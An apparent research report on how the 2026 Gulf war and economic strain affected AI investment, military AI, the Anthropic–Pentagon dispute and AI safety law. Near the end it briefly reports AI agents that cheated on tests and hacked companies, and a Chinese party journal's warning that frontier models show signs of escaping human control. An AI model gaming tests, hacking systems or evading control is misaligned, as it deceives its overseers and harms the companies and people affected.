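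The direct loss to AI was small because the sites Iran hit in the first weeks of the war weren't AI data centres, but the loss of future projects could be much larger. The United Arab Emirates is planning a data-centre complex that would use five gigawatts of power, and OpenAI was to take a fifth of it. The Revolutionary Guard has threatened to destroy OpenAI's part, and by September OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease. The war is an obvious reason for the delay, but it may not be the only one. Amelia Michael, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, has pointed out that power is more expensive in the Emirates than in the United States.

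Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10 percent of the world's AI data centres, and expected the loss of Gulf money to matter more. The sovereign wealth funds of the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar own more than $5 trillion in assets, and Gulf investors have reportedly invested or pledged up to $300 billion in AI. In a leaked 2025 memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and said he would seek some of it despite his discomfort at enriching dictators.

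The war cut the region's income. In October the IMF forecast that the Saudi economy would shrink by 3.3 percent in 2026 and that the economies of Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar would each shrink by more than 10 percent, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). But a fund can keep investing without new oil income by selling assets. Selling 1 percent of $5 trillion in assets would raise $50 billion, roughly what Gulf investors put into AI each year. In March the Emirates and Saudi Arabia both said they had no plans to change their investment strategies.

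AI companies could probably have managed without Gulf money. Losing all $50 billion a year of it would equal about 7 percent of what the four largest American cloud and internet companies plan to spend in 2026. Some of the money Anthropic raised in November may have come from Gulf investors, but the war clearly hadn't left the company short of investors.

### What the companies spent

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft build most of the world's large data centres. Each year they tell investors roughly how much capital spending to expect, and they revise the figures every quarter. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects their plans for 2026. The table shows them in billions of dollars, using the midpoint where a company gave a range.

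| Company | January, before the war | July | October | Change since January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | At least 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 | Up to 21% |
| Meta | 125 | 137.5 | 140 | 12% |
| Google | 180 | 200 | 200 | 11% |
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | 10% |

In January, the four companies together planned to spend more than $640 billion. By October, they planned to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion, roughly 14 percent more. Microsoft's January figure is an estimate, but the total for the other three companies also rose 11 percent, from $505 billion to $560 billion at the middle of the range.

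The plans stopped growing after July, when the fighting got worse, but the timing looks like a coincidence. Only Microsoft reduced its plan, which it blamed on other companies delivering capacity late. Actual spending kept accelerating. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 22 percent more than in the second and 84 percent more than a year before. Amazon and Google told investors to expect a large increase in 2027, and Charles Fitzgerald thinks the four could together spend a trillion dollars.

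More dollars don't necessarily mean more compute. If data centres cost 10 percent more to build than the companies assumed in January, a 14 percent increase in the budget would buy less than 4 percent more capacity. Some costs have certainly risen. Aluminium, for example, cost 20 to 30 percent more by June than a year earlier, partly because of the disruption in the Gulf. So the revisions since January may largely reflect inflation, although inflation could hardly explain an 84 percent rise in a year.

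Most of this money goes into commercial data centres, so the figures are also weak evidence about whether the war made armies spend more on AI.

### War and AI in the IMF's forecasts

The IMF published three forecasts for the world economy during the war. Each time, it assumed that oil would be more expensive and that the strait would take longer to reopen, but its growth forecast for 2026 hardly changed.

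| Forecast | Assumption about the strait | Average oil price, 2026 | World growth, 2026 | World growth, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Disruption fades by mid-2026 | $82 | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| July | Begins to reopen in mid-July | $89 | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| October | Reopens in March 2027 | $96 | 3.1% | 3.4% |

In April the IMF also said that without the war it would have forecast global growth of 3.4 percent for 2026. By that estimate, the war reduced growth by about 0.3 percentage points. In the IMF's "adverse scenario", with oil at $100, growth fell to 2.5 percent. By October the expected oil price was close to $100, but the IMF still forecast 3.1 percent. The comparison isn't exact, because the adverse scenario also assumed higher inflation, but the world economy clearly did better than the IMF had feared.

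Part of the reason is unrelated to AI. In October the IMF estimated that closing the strait would by itself have cut growth by 0.9 percentage points. Gulf producers found other routes, countries elsewhere pumped more oil, and buyers used up their stocks. The world also needs less oil for each dollar of output than it used to. Together, these factors reduced the loss to about 0.3 points.

The IMF's July update describes the war and the technology boom as "pushing in opposite directions". *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reports that strong spending on AI infrastructure was the main reason the growth outlook improved slightly in October. The upgrades were especially large for countries that supply AI hardware, such as South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand.

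South Korea is the most informative case because it depends heavily on Middle Eastern energy and should have suffered badly. Yet the IMF raised its forecast for Korean growth in 2026 from 1.9 percent in April to 2.6 percent in July, which its *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026) attributes to AI hardware exports and investment. Korea's economy grew at an annual rate of 7.5 percent in the first quarter, more than four times what the IMF had predicted. This is weaker evidence of the war's effect, since two of the three months were over before the fighting began.

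Countries without a share in the AI boom did worse. The IMF's October report says that 32 economies now produce 95 percent of the world's growth, compared with 54 in April, and that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Poor countries that import energy and make no chips had to pay more for fuel as their currencies weakened. Research on income and conflict suggests that economic stress can lead to disorder. If it does, the disorder would probably occur in these countries, far from the laboratories building frontier AI.

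The IMF concluded that AI largely protected the economy from the war. This doesn't show whether the war held back AI, because an AI boom 10 percent smaller than it would have been in peacetime could still have been large enough to keep the world economy growing.

### Signs of strain

The war is most likely to affect AI companies in the United States through interest rates. Before the war, investors expected central banks to cut rates in 2026. Higher energy prices pushed up inflation, and by June investors were preparing for increases instead. The yield on ten-year government bonds was approaching 4.5 percent.

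A single project can bear a small increase in interest rates. Suppose a company borrows $40 billion for a data centre and spends 65 percent of the loan on servers and networking equipment that last six years, the share and lifetime Google gives for its own equipment. The equipment loses about $4.3 billion in value each year. An extra percentage point of interest on the whole loan costs $0.4 billion a year, less than a tenth of that. A project that depends on such a small difference was probably already a poor investment.

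The danger is greater if lenders lose confidence in the whole industry, because even the largest companies can now barely pay for their data centres out of their own profits. Their free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, was $62 billion over the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta, though Google's figure included a European fine. The companies' own spending decisions caused the decline, not the war, but they now have much less protection against the next shock than they had against this one.

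They would also find it hard to cut back quickly. Google alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Such commitments would keep compute growing for some time after a crash, as Todd expected, but Google has to pay for them even if its revenue is lower than expected.

Data centre delays are weaker evidence of economic damage than they appear. Bloomberg reported in April that companies expected to delay or cancel about half of the American data centres planned for 2026. The Asia Group attributed this to a shortage of transformers and switchgear, which can take three to five years to deliver. Equipment that arrives in 2026 after a wait that long must have been ordered well before the war. The war could still lengthen waits for new orders, because it raised the cost of copper, aluminium and freight.

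The Asia Group worries most that many small cost increases that companies could manage separately could add up. It also says expensive power could turn the public against data centres. It mentions a possible cycle in which AI spending has kept investors calm about the war while the war gradually makes that spending more expensive. By December the cycle had done little harm to spending plans, but the plans in the table date from October, before the worst weeks of the fall in AI shares.

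### How much one war can prove

Measuring the war's effect on AI investment requires an estimate of what companies would have spent without it. The war did no harm when measured against the plans they announced in January, but that baseline may be too low because these companies tend to raise their plans during the year. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta raised their combined plans from roughly $240 billion at the start of the year to roughly $290 billion in October, an increase of about a fifth. In 2026 the same three companies raised their plans by only 11 percent.

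The war probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the companies started 2026 with far larger plans, and chipmakers and builders can only expand so fast. But the comparison shows how easily record spending could mask a real effect. If the war had cut the four companies' spending by 5 percent, they would have spent nearly $40 billion less, about the combined cost of Meta's new projects in Louisiana and Texas, and still set a record.

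Comparing regions helps a little in judging whether the war cut AI investment or redirected it. The war endangered data centres in the Gulf and raised gas prices sharply in Asia, but it hardly changed gas prices in the United States. Construction in the Gulf faced serious problems while spending by American companies grew, which suggests that the war affected where these companies built more than how much. As in the studies of climate and conflict, however, this comparison would not show the effect of anything that hit every region at once, such as higher interest rates.

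AI investment kept growing rapidly in 2026 despite a war that disrupted oil exports for most of a year and at one point raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70 percent. A small slowdown remains possible, and so does a delayed one, because many of the data centres that companies decided against in 2026 would not have opened until 2028.

AI might not get through a different shock as easily. Chipmakers survived this one because they could outbid other customers for gas and helium. If a war closed Taiwan's ports or damaged its factories, higher bids would not help chip buyers, because nobody could make the chips.

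### Research in earlier recessions

Companies tend to cut research when the economy shrinks, a pattern the economist Gadi Barlevy documented in 2007 for the United States. After the financial crisis, American business spending on research and development fell by about 4 percent between 2008 and 2010. In theory, a recession should be a good time for research, because orders are down and engineers can move from production to new products with fewer lost sales.

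A lack of credit seems to be one reason. In a 2012 study of French companies, Philippe Aghion and co-authors found that firms with easy access to credit put a larger share of their investment into research during downturns, as the theory predicts. Firms that struggled to borrow put in a smaller share. If the same is true of AI, a laboratory that depends on outside investors should be more sensitive to a recession than Google. The fall in free cash flow suggests that even Google is more like the firms that struggled to borrow than it was a year ago.

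Governments can replace some of the research funding that companies cut in a downturn. The American stimulus law of 2009 gave $10.4 billion to the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research, and $3 billion to the National Science Foundation. This moved some research from companies to universities and public institutes. Similar spending in an AI slump might favour safety research, which earns companies little, but only if politicians asked for it.

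The dot-com bust is the closest precedent for a collapse in technology investment. The Nasdaq index lost 78 percent of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, and telecommunications companies that had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, such as WorldCom and Global Crossing, went bankrupt. Yet American businesses cut their research spending by only a few percent in 2002. The cables remained, and internet companies later used them at low cost.

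An AI bust would leave less behind than the telecoms bust did. Fibre lasts for decades, but Google expects its servers to be useful for only six years, so laboratories that bought cheap compute after a bust would soon have to pay for new chips. The buildings and power connections would last much longer, so a slump in chip purchases would probably be easier to reverse than a slump in construction.

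### The chip shortage and the CHIPS Act

The pandemic shows how a shock can change what governments pay for. In the spring of 2020, carmakers expected a long slump and cancelled their chip orders. People working at home bought more computers and games consoles, and the makers of those devices took the spare chipmaking capacity. When demand for cars returned, carmakers couldn't get enough chips. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the shortage cost the car industry $210 billion in revenue in 2021.

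The CHIPS Act followed in August 2022. Most of its $280 billion was authorized for science, but later Congresses would have to approve the funding. The law provided $52.7 billion for semiconductors, including $39 billion in factory subsidies, and added a tax credit worth 25 percent of the investment in a new plant. TSMC received $6.6 billion for its Arizona factories.

Senators introduced the first version of the bill in June 2020, before most people had noticed a shortage, because they were worried about China and about America's dependence on Taiwan. Congress approved the subsidy programme in January 2021 but gave it no money. Idle car factories then made the problem obvious to voters who had never thought about semiconductors. The shortage probably helped the programme get its funding, but it might have achieved much less if nobody had written the bill beforehand.

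The law also shows how slowly such responses work. TSMC began producing advanced chips in Arizona at the end of 2024, nearly five years after the pandemic began and more than two years after the law passed. Congress passed it before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject, so the factories were ready in time for a boom that few of its members had foreseen. If the Gulf war leads governments to subsidise helium reserves, power stations or transformer factories for AI, most of the new capacity won't arrive before the end of the decade.

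## Whether war speeds up AI development

War could put AI into more weapons without improving the best AI models. For example, a Ukrainian engineer can program a cheap drone to follow a tank without changing what researchers in San Francisco are working on. There is good evidence that war speeds up military uses of AI, but much less that it speeds up frontier AI, and one company's experience in 2026 counts against the idea that it does.

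### Ukraine since 2022

According to Kwa, armies buy drones because they work, but the fighting in Ukraine has changed which drones work. Both sides jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, often just before the drone reaches its target. Engineers responded by putting a small vision model on the drone. The pilot picks a target on a screen, the model locks on to it, and the drone can finish the attack even if it loses contact.

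In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, Kateryna Bondar wrote that such software had raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs an average of about 1.3 drones per hit, down from nearly seven.

AI-guided drones were still rare in 2024, when they made up about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine produced. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment…* (2026), Katja Bego of the London think tank Chatham House warns against overstating how autonomous they are. She explains that AI mainly helps pilots lock on to targets and get past jamming, though automation is spreading quickly. Ren expected armies under pressure to give their weapons more autonomy. These drones are a modest example, since the software takes over only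 the last part of the flight and a person usually still chooses the target.

The war has also shortened the time between designing a system and using it. Ukrainian start-ups can test a product at the front, change it and send it back. Permissive rules also let the army buy new products quickly. Bego cites several reports that Ukrainian drones and AI systems routinely outperform those of Western companies.

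Fighting also produces data. By the end of 2024, a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected about two million hours of drone video. This footage can help train a vision model to recognise a camouflaged tank from above, but it would do little to help a frontier model write software or prove theorems.

### The war with Iran

Much less is public about AI in the war with Iran. American forces used Claude, Anthropic's family of models. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products then being used in Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). But the war didn't introduce Claude, which American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024.

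Military secrecy makes it hard to tell what difference Claude made. Anthropic can't see what the military asks its models, and in June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company didn't know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab. The strike killed 156 people, according to Amnesty International.

Ukrainian specialists also went to help Gulf states and American forces defend themselves against Iranian drones in this war, Bego reports. This is some of the clearest evidence that fighting itself creates useful expertise, since richer armies had to ask for it.

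The Pentagon was already rushing to adopt AI before the war with Iran. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, issued an AI strategy that called for deploying new models within 30 days of their public release. In it, he told officials to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. Hegseth was openly making the trade-off that pessimists fear, but he did so seven weeks before the first strikes on Iran. The Pentagon had requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 budget year even earlier, in June 2025. The war in Ukraine and rivalry with China may have influenced both decisions.

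### Whether middle powers gain ground

Investors have also put more money into military technology. Bego reports that defence technology start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. A broader count puts all private defence investment in 2025 at over $48 billion. European Union governments spent about €381 billion on defence that year, nearly twice as much as a decade earlier, and a growing share went to new technology.

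Bego argues that this money could help middle powers catch up in AI. A military contract gives a young company its first large customer, which helps it attract engineers and investors. Other companies then set up nearby, and some sell civilian products. Silicon Valley grew partly this way during the Cold War. Combat experience can also provide knowledge that funding alone can't. Israel, which draws on both, has the world's seventh-strongest AI industry by one ranking, although its economy is the 29th largest.

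Her figures give limited support to the idea of Europe catching up. Venture investment in military and dual-use AI (AI with both civilian and military uses) grew by about 80 percent in the European Union between 2024 and 2025, which she presents as among the fastest growth in any major market. But if it more than doubled in the United States and Europe together, it must have grown faster outside the European Union than inside it. The two figures may cover different kinds of companies, so the comparison is rough. Bego acknowledges that the United States still invests about three times as much in defence technology as all European members of NATO combined.

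She separates the race to build the most advanced AI from the races to spread it through the economy and to find uses for it, and thinks smaller countries are better placed in the last two. That seems right. Ukraine can lead the world in cheap drones without competing to build the most advanced AI, so its success wouldn't add another team to the race model.

Military AI could still affect the frontier race by making governments trust each other less. China expects private companies to help modernise its armed forces, and American officials cite this policy to justify restricting chip exports. As American AI companies move closer to the Pentagon, Bego expects other countries to become similarly suspicious of them. She also warns that governments and companies that depend on each other may feel pressure to remove safeguards and deploy AI too soon.

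### Defence money and the frontier

During the Cold War, government contracts paid for early work on semiconductors, satellite navigation and the internet, and companies later found civilian uses for them. With AI, companies have mostly developed the technology first and militaries have adopted it afterward. The Pentagon buys versions of models that companies built for commercial customers, and the Chinese military has used models from the commercial laboratory DeepSeek in its experiments with autonomous drones. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close ties between the American military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but such ties don't mean that the military is paying to develop the most advanced models.

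The table compares some defence budgets and investments with the roughly $730 billion of capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan for 2026.

| Defence money | Amount | Share of $730 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two-year Pentagon agreement, at most | $0.2 billion | 0.03% |
| Venture capital for defence start-ups, January–October 2025 | $7.7 billion | 1.1% |
| Pentagon request for autonomous systems, 2026 | $13.4 billion | 1.8% |
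| All private defence investment, 2025 | More than $48 billion | 6.6% |

The four companies spend only part of this money on frontier models. Even if that part were a tenth, or $73 billion, it would exceed every figure in the table. Most of the defence money also goes on things like drones that don't advance frontier models.

Anthropic provides a rough test of whether defence money speeds up frontier AI development. If it does, Anthropic should have fallen behind after losing its Pentagon business just as a war began. Instead, by METR's estimate its progress sped up, and it had no trouble raising money in November. The dispute with the Pentagon also brought Anthropic publicity and new customers, which weakens the test. But the lost business, worth $200 million over two years, was too small to determine how fast the company could train models.

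Urgency could matter more than money. A government that feared defeat might give laboratories secret data, faster permits for power stations or first claim on scarce chips. But it could also slow frontier research by reserving data centres for military work. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 American law, lets the president require companies to put defence orders ahead of others. The government took no step this drastic in the first nine months of the Gulf war.

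Bego thinks that concern about national security could lead governments to rescue the AI industry in a crash. Military money that is trivial in a boom could then matter a great deal.

### Research in the Second World War

The best historical evidence on wartime research comes from *America, Jump-Started*, a 2023 article by Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat. It covers the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran much of the American government's research during the Second World War. The office signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth about $536 million, for work on radar, penicillin and many other technologies.

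Gross and Sampat used records of patents from these contracts to see which counties had done the research and in which fields. They then compared patenting before and after the war in places that did a lot of wartime research in a field, such as electronics, and places that did little. Patenting grew faster in the places that had done more, and the difference lasted until at least the 1970s. These places also gained more high-technology companies and jobs. US invention as a whole shifted towards the technologies the agency had funded.

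Local comparisons like these can exaggerate the national effect. If an inventor moves from Ohio to Boston because of the new laboratories there, Boston's gain is partly Ohio's loss. Some of the favoured places also kept receiving military money during the Cold War, so wartime research may not fully explain their later success.

Still, the programme had lasting effects even though it cost only about 0.05 percent of American economic output during the war years. The Pentagon's request for autonomous systems in 2026 is about 0.04 percent of output, although much of it is for buying equipment. So the sums in the table aren't too small to have any effect.

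The biggest difference is the amount of private money already going to the same work. In 1940 few companies would have paid for microwave radar, so government money funded research that otherwise wouldn't have happened. In 2026 competing companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. Another $10 billion of government money would add little at the frontier, though it could matter a lot in areas that companies neglect.

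The wartime programme was also better at applying discoveries than at making them. Alexander Fleming had discovered penicillin in 1928, and British scientists brought the key component of microwave radar to the United States in 1940. During the war, both became products that armies could use in large numbers. Ukraine's drone makers have likewise adapted existing vision software to an urgent need.

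The atomic bomb is the main counterexample. The American government spent about $2 billion on it and created a new technology within a few years. No company would have paid for the project, and many leading physicists joined it because they feared Germany would build a bomb first. A war between the United States and China might produce a similar effort in AI, although the war with Iran did not.

The regional effects also took decades to develop fully. If AI advances as quickly as Christiano and others expect, a new cluster of AI companies around a military laboratory would form too late to change the race.

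### The Pentagon and Anthropic

War might also change who decides how AI is used. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the clearest case so far of a government trying to make a frontier developer drop its safety limits.

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two prohibitions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

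That autumn the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth's January strategy then made "any lawful use" a requirement for every AI contract.

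On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. The threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

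Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said no military contractor could do any business with the company.

Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Anthropic on classified systems. It had asked for much the same limits as Anthropic on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it had to revise the agreement afterwards, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The Pentagon plainly used the pressure that lowers safety in the race model, since Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. But OpenAI's request for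 similar limits suggests that competition had not eliminated them.

The first strikes on Iran came the next day. Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March, and a day later one of his deputies, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. They didn't reach one, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws.

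The cases went in opposite directions:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March | District court, California | Temporarily blocked the government's measures |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case |
| 27 August | District court, California | Ruled that the measures before it were illegal |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the designation under the other law, by two votes to one |

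In August the California court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. Judge Rita Lin saw no evidence that the company could sabotage its models, because a deployed model doesn't change, Anthropic can't access it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before use. She also noted that officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in sensitive work while calling the company a threat. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but not to impose such broad penalties. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

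A month later the appeals court found "ample support" for the designation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's job and that he had not exceeded his powers, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

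On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the president's side in three major cases since 2018. As of the start of December, Anthropic has won against the wider ban, but the ruling it lost still keeps it out of military work.

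The Pentagon replaced Anthropic's models anyway, in about seven months. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon expected in September to have all classified work off the models by October, and was starting to use frontier models adapted for the military. It has since said that it no longer uses Anthropic's products.

### Whether the war caused the pressure

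The Pentagon made its demand in autumn 2025, months before the war with Iran, so the fighting can't have caused it. The motive may have been political. Trump officials had been attacking Anthropic since 2025 for supporting AI regulation, and the California court concluded that they wanted to make a public example of the company.

The war may still have influenced the timing. Hegseth's deadline expired the day before the first strikes, and senior officials, who presumably knew that an attack was likely, may have wanted the matter settled before the fighting started. Earlier operations could have mattered too. News reports in February said the military had used Claude in its intervention in Venezuela, and Michael later complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of its technology during active operations. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object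 to that use.

Banning Anthropic was an odd response, though, if military need was the main motive. The Pentagon was using Claude in Iran and needed more than a month to replace it. Forcing the company to keep supplying Claude would have made more sense, and Hegseth threatened to do that but didn't.

The war had a clearer effect in court. In April, on the day the United States and Iran agreed to their first ceasefire, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation. It gave less weight to Anthropic's financial losses than to the harm of judges managing the military's AI suppliers "during an active military conflict". The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) didn't decide at that stage whether the designation was legal, so the war helped to keep a disputed penalty in force for months.

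Courts did not always side with the government during the war. The California court had blocked the government's measures less than two weeks earlier, while the fighting was still going on.

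## Whether crises loosen or tighten AI safety rules

A government at war may suspend rules that slow its factories and laboratories, and one in a recession may do the same to protect jobs. AI safety rules seem vulnerable because they slow companies down and nobody can point to the accidents they prevented. But disasters also led to much of the world's safety law, including rules on how oil tankers are designed and how much capital banks must hold. A crisis might therefore lead governments to pass AI rules that they wouldn't pass in calm years.

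There are good examples of crises both loosening and tightening rules. Which happens seems to depend on whether people blame the regulated industry for the crisis.

### Who gets the blame

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland used the term "potential focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that officials and the public learn about at the same time. It is only potential because many disasters change nothing. An event is more likely to lead to a law if some group already has a proposal and can use the event to promote it. Congress had argued for about 14 years over who should pay for oil spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989. Within 17 months, the Oil Pollution Act had made shipowners pay more and required double hulls on new tankers.

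The 2008 financial crisis affected regulation differently across industries. Voters blamed the banks, and in 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act to regulate them more strictly. Few people blamed power stations or start-ups for the crisis. A bill to limit carbon emissions passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but failed in the Senate a year later, after opponents called it a threat to jobs. In 2012 the JOBS Act relaxed disclosure rules for young companies raising money. Recessions also seem to reduce interest in distant dangers. Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found in 2010 that when unemployment rose in an American state, people there searched Google less for "global warming".

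German nuclear policy moved in opposite directions after two crises. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, the German government closed eight reactors at once and promised to close the rest by 2022. After Russia cut off gas in 2022, the government kept the last three reactors running for an extra three and a half months.

Rules adopted after a disaster can weaken as memories of it fade. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which American banks automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, collapsed five years later.

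If blame matters this much, a drought or a war in the Gulf would probably loosen AI rules or leave them unchanged, because hardly anyone would hold AI companies responsible. But an accident caused by AI would probably tighten them.

### Covid-19

Nobody blamed the pandemic on AI, and many people hoped AI would help solve it. *Artificial intelligence in a crisis needs ethics with urgency* (Asaf Tzachor and co-authors, 2020) warned that governments and hospitals would be tempted to skip the usual checks on AI tools for tracking infections or diagnosing patients. It called for faster checks, with early work to anticipate problems, tests that tried to make systems fail, and independent oversight.

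Worries about haste were justified. In 2021 Michael Roberts and co-authors reviewed 62 studies of AI models for detecting Covid-19 in chest scans and found none fit for use in hospitals. Most of these models were never used outside research, so they wasted effort more than they harmed patients.

Governments did waive rules, including some that covered AI and the data it uses:

| Waiver | Began | Ended | Length |
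|---|---|---|---|
| American makers of medical imaging systems, including some AI software, could modify products without the usual review | April 2020 | November 2023 | 43 months |
| American doctors could treat patients over ordinary video apps without privacy penalties | March 2020 | May 2023 | 38 months |
| English health bodies had to share confidential patient data to fight the virus | March 2020 | June 2022 | 27 months |

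All three emergency exemptions ended, which counts against the fear that such exemptions become permanent. Officials had tied them to a declared emergency or an expiry date, so keeping them would have required a new decision. But some arrangements made under them lasted longer. Palantir, an American data company, began working on England's pandemic data for £1. In 2023 it led the group that won a £330 million contract to run a permanent data platform for the health service.

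Even a temporary exemption from AI testing could last too long. If Christiano is right about the next three years, a 43-month exemption would cover the whole period when testing matters most.

The pandemic also produced a backlash against an algorithm. England cancelled its school exams in 2020 and used a statistical model to help set grades. The model lowered about 39 percent of the grades that teachers had recommended for 18-year-olds. Students blamed the algorithm for their results, rather than the pandemic, and protested. The government abandoned the model's grades four days after publishing them.

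The EU's plans for AI regulation survived the pandemic too. The European Commission published its first detailed ideas in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021, while much of Europe was still under restrictions.

### The laws of 2026

The Gulf war is a harder test of the two expectations because several governments changed their AI rules during it. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed duties for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that help choose whom to hire or who gets a loan. It delayed one group of duties by 16 months, to December 2027, and another, for AI inside products such as lifts and medical devices, by a year, to August 2028.

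The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, three months before the war. It said that technical standards weren't ready, some countries had yet to appoint regulators, and companies needed lower costs. The amendment took effect six days before the first group of duties would have begun, so the old deadline explains its timing better than the war does.

Older economic strains did matter. The EU's campaign to simplify its rules owes much to a 2024 report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank. He complained about the burden of digital regulation and found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, partly because of the gas crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The war in Ukraine may therefore have helped to loosen the AI Act, slowly and along with many other causes.

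The delay to the EU AI Act's high-risk rules has a limited effect on the AI race because developers of frontier models have separate duties under the Act. Those duties began to apply in August 2025, and the delay doesn't change them.

The same amendment also set a ban, from December 2026, on "nudification" apps, which create fake sexual images of real people. Lawmakers added it after users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made such images of women and children on a large scale that winter. The amendment therefore relaxed rules that companies had complained were costly, while tightening them in an area where AI had visibly hurt people.

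New York's RAISE Act also predates the war. The state legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating the maximum fine for a first violation down from $10 million to $1 million. From January 2027, large frontier developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Lobbying and a wish to match California's law, rather than a crisis, weakened the act before it took effect.

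In July 2026, during the war, the governor of Illinois signed a law that makes large frontier developers pay for yearly independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any American state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law's sponsors later explained their concerns in a statement with their counterparts from New York and California. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that cheated on tests and hacked companies, and calls this "a warning shot to us all". It doesn't mention war, energy or the economy.

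Their statement can't show why the three laws passed, because companies disclosed most of the hacks from late July onwards, after legislators had done their work. As with the Oil Pollution Act, the proposals came before the disaster, but this time lawmakers passed them without waiting for it.

In November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering AI systems from design to retirement. The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human control. The journal doesn't speak for the agency, but its concern was AI itself rather than an outside crisis.

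| Change | When it began | Main reasons given | War or economic strain among them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delay for high-risk AI | Proposed November 2025 | Late standards, costs to business | Economic strain, but not the Gulf war |
| EU ban on nudification apps | After the Grok scandal of winter 2025–26 | Fake sexual images | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Passed June 2025 | Severe harm from frontier models | No |
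| Illinois audit law | Signed July 2026 | Companies racing ahead of safety | Not in the sponsors' later statement |
| China's promised laws and standards | Announced November 2026 | Fear of losing control of AI, in the party journal | No sign of it |

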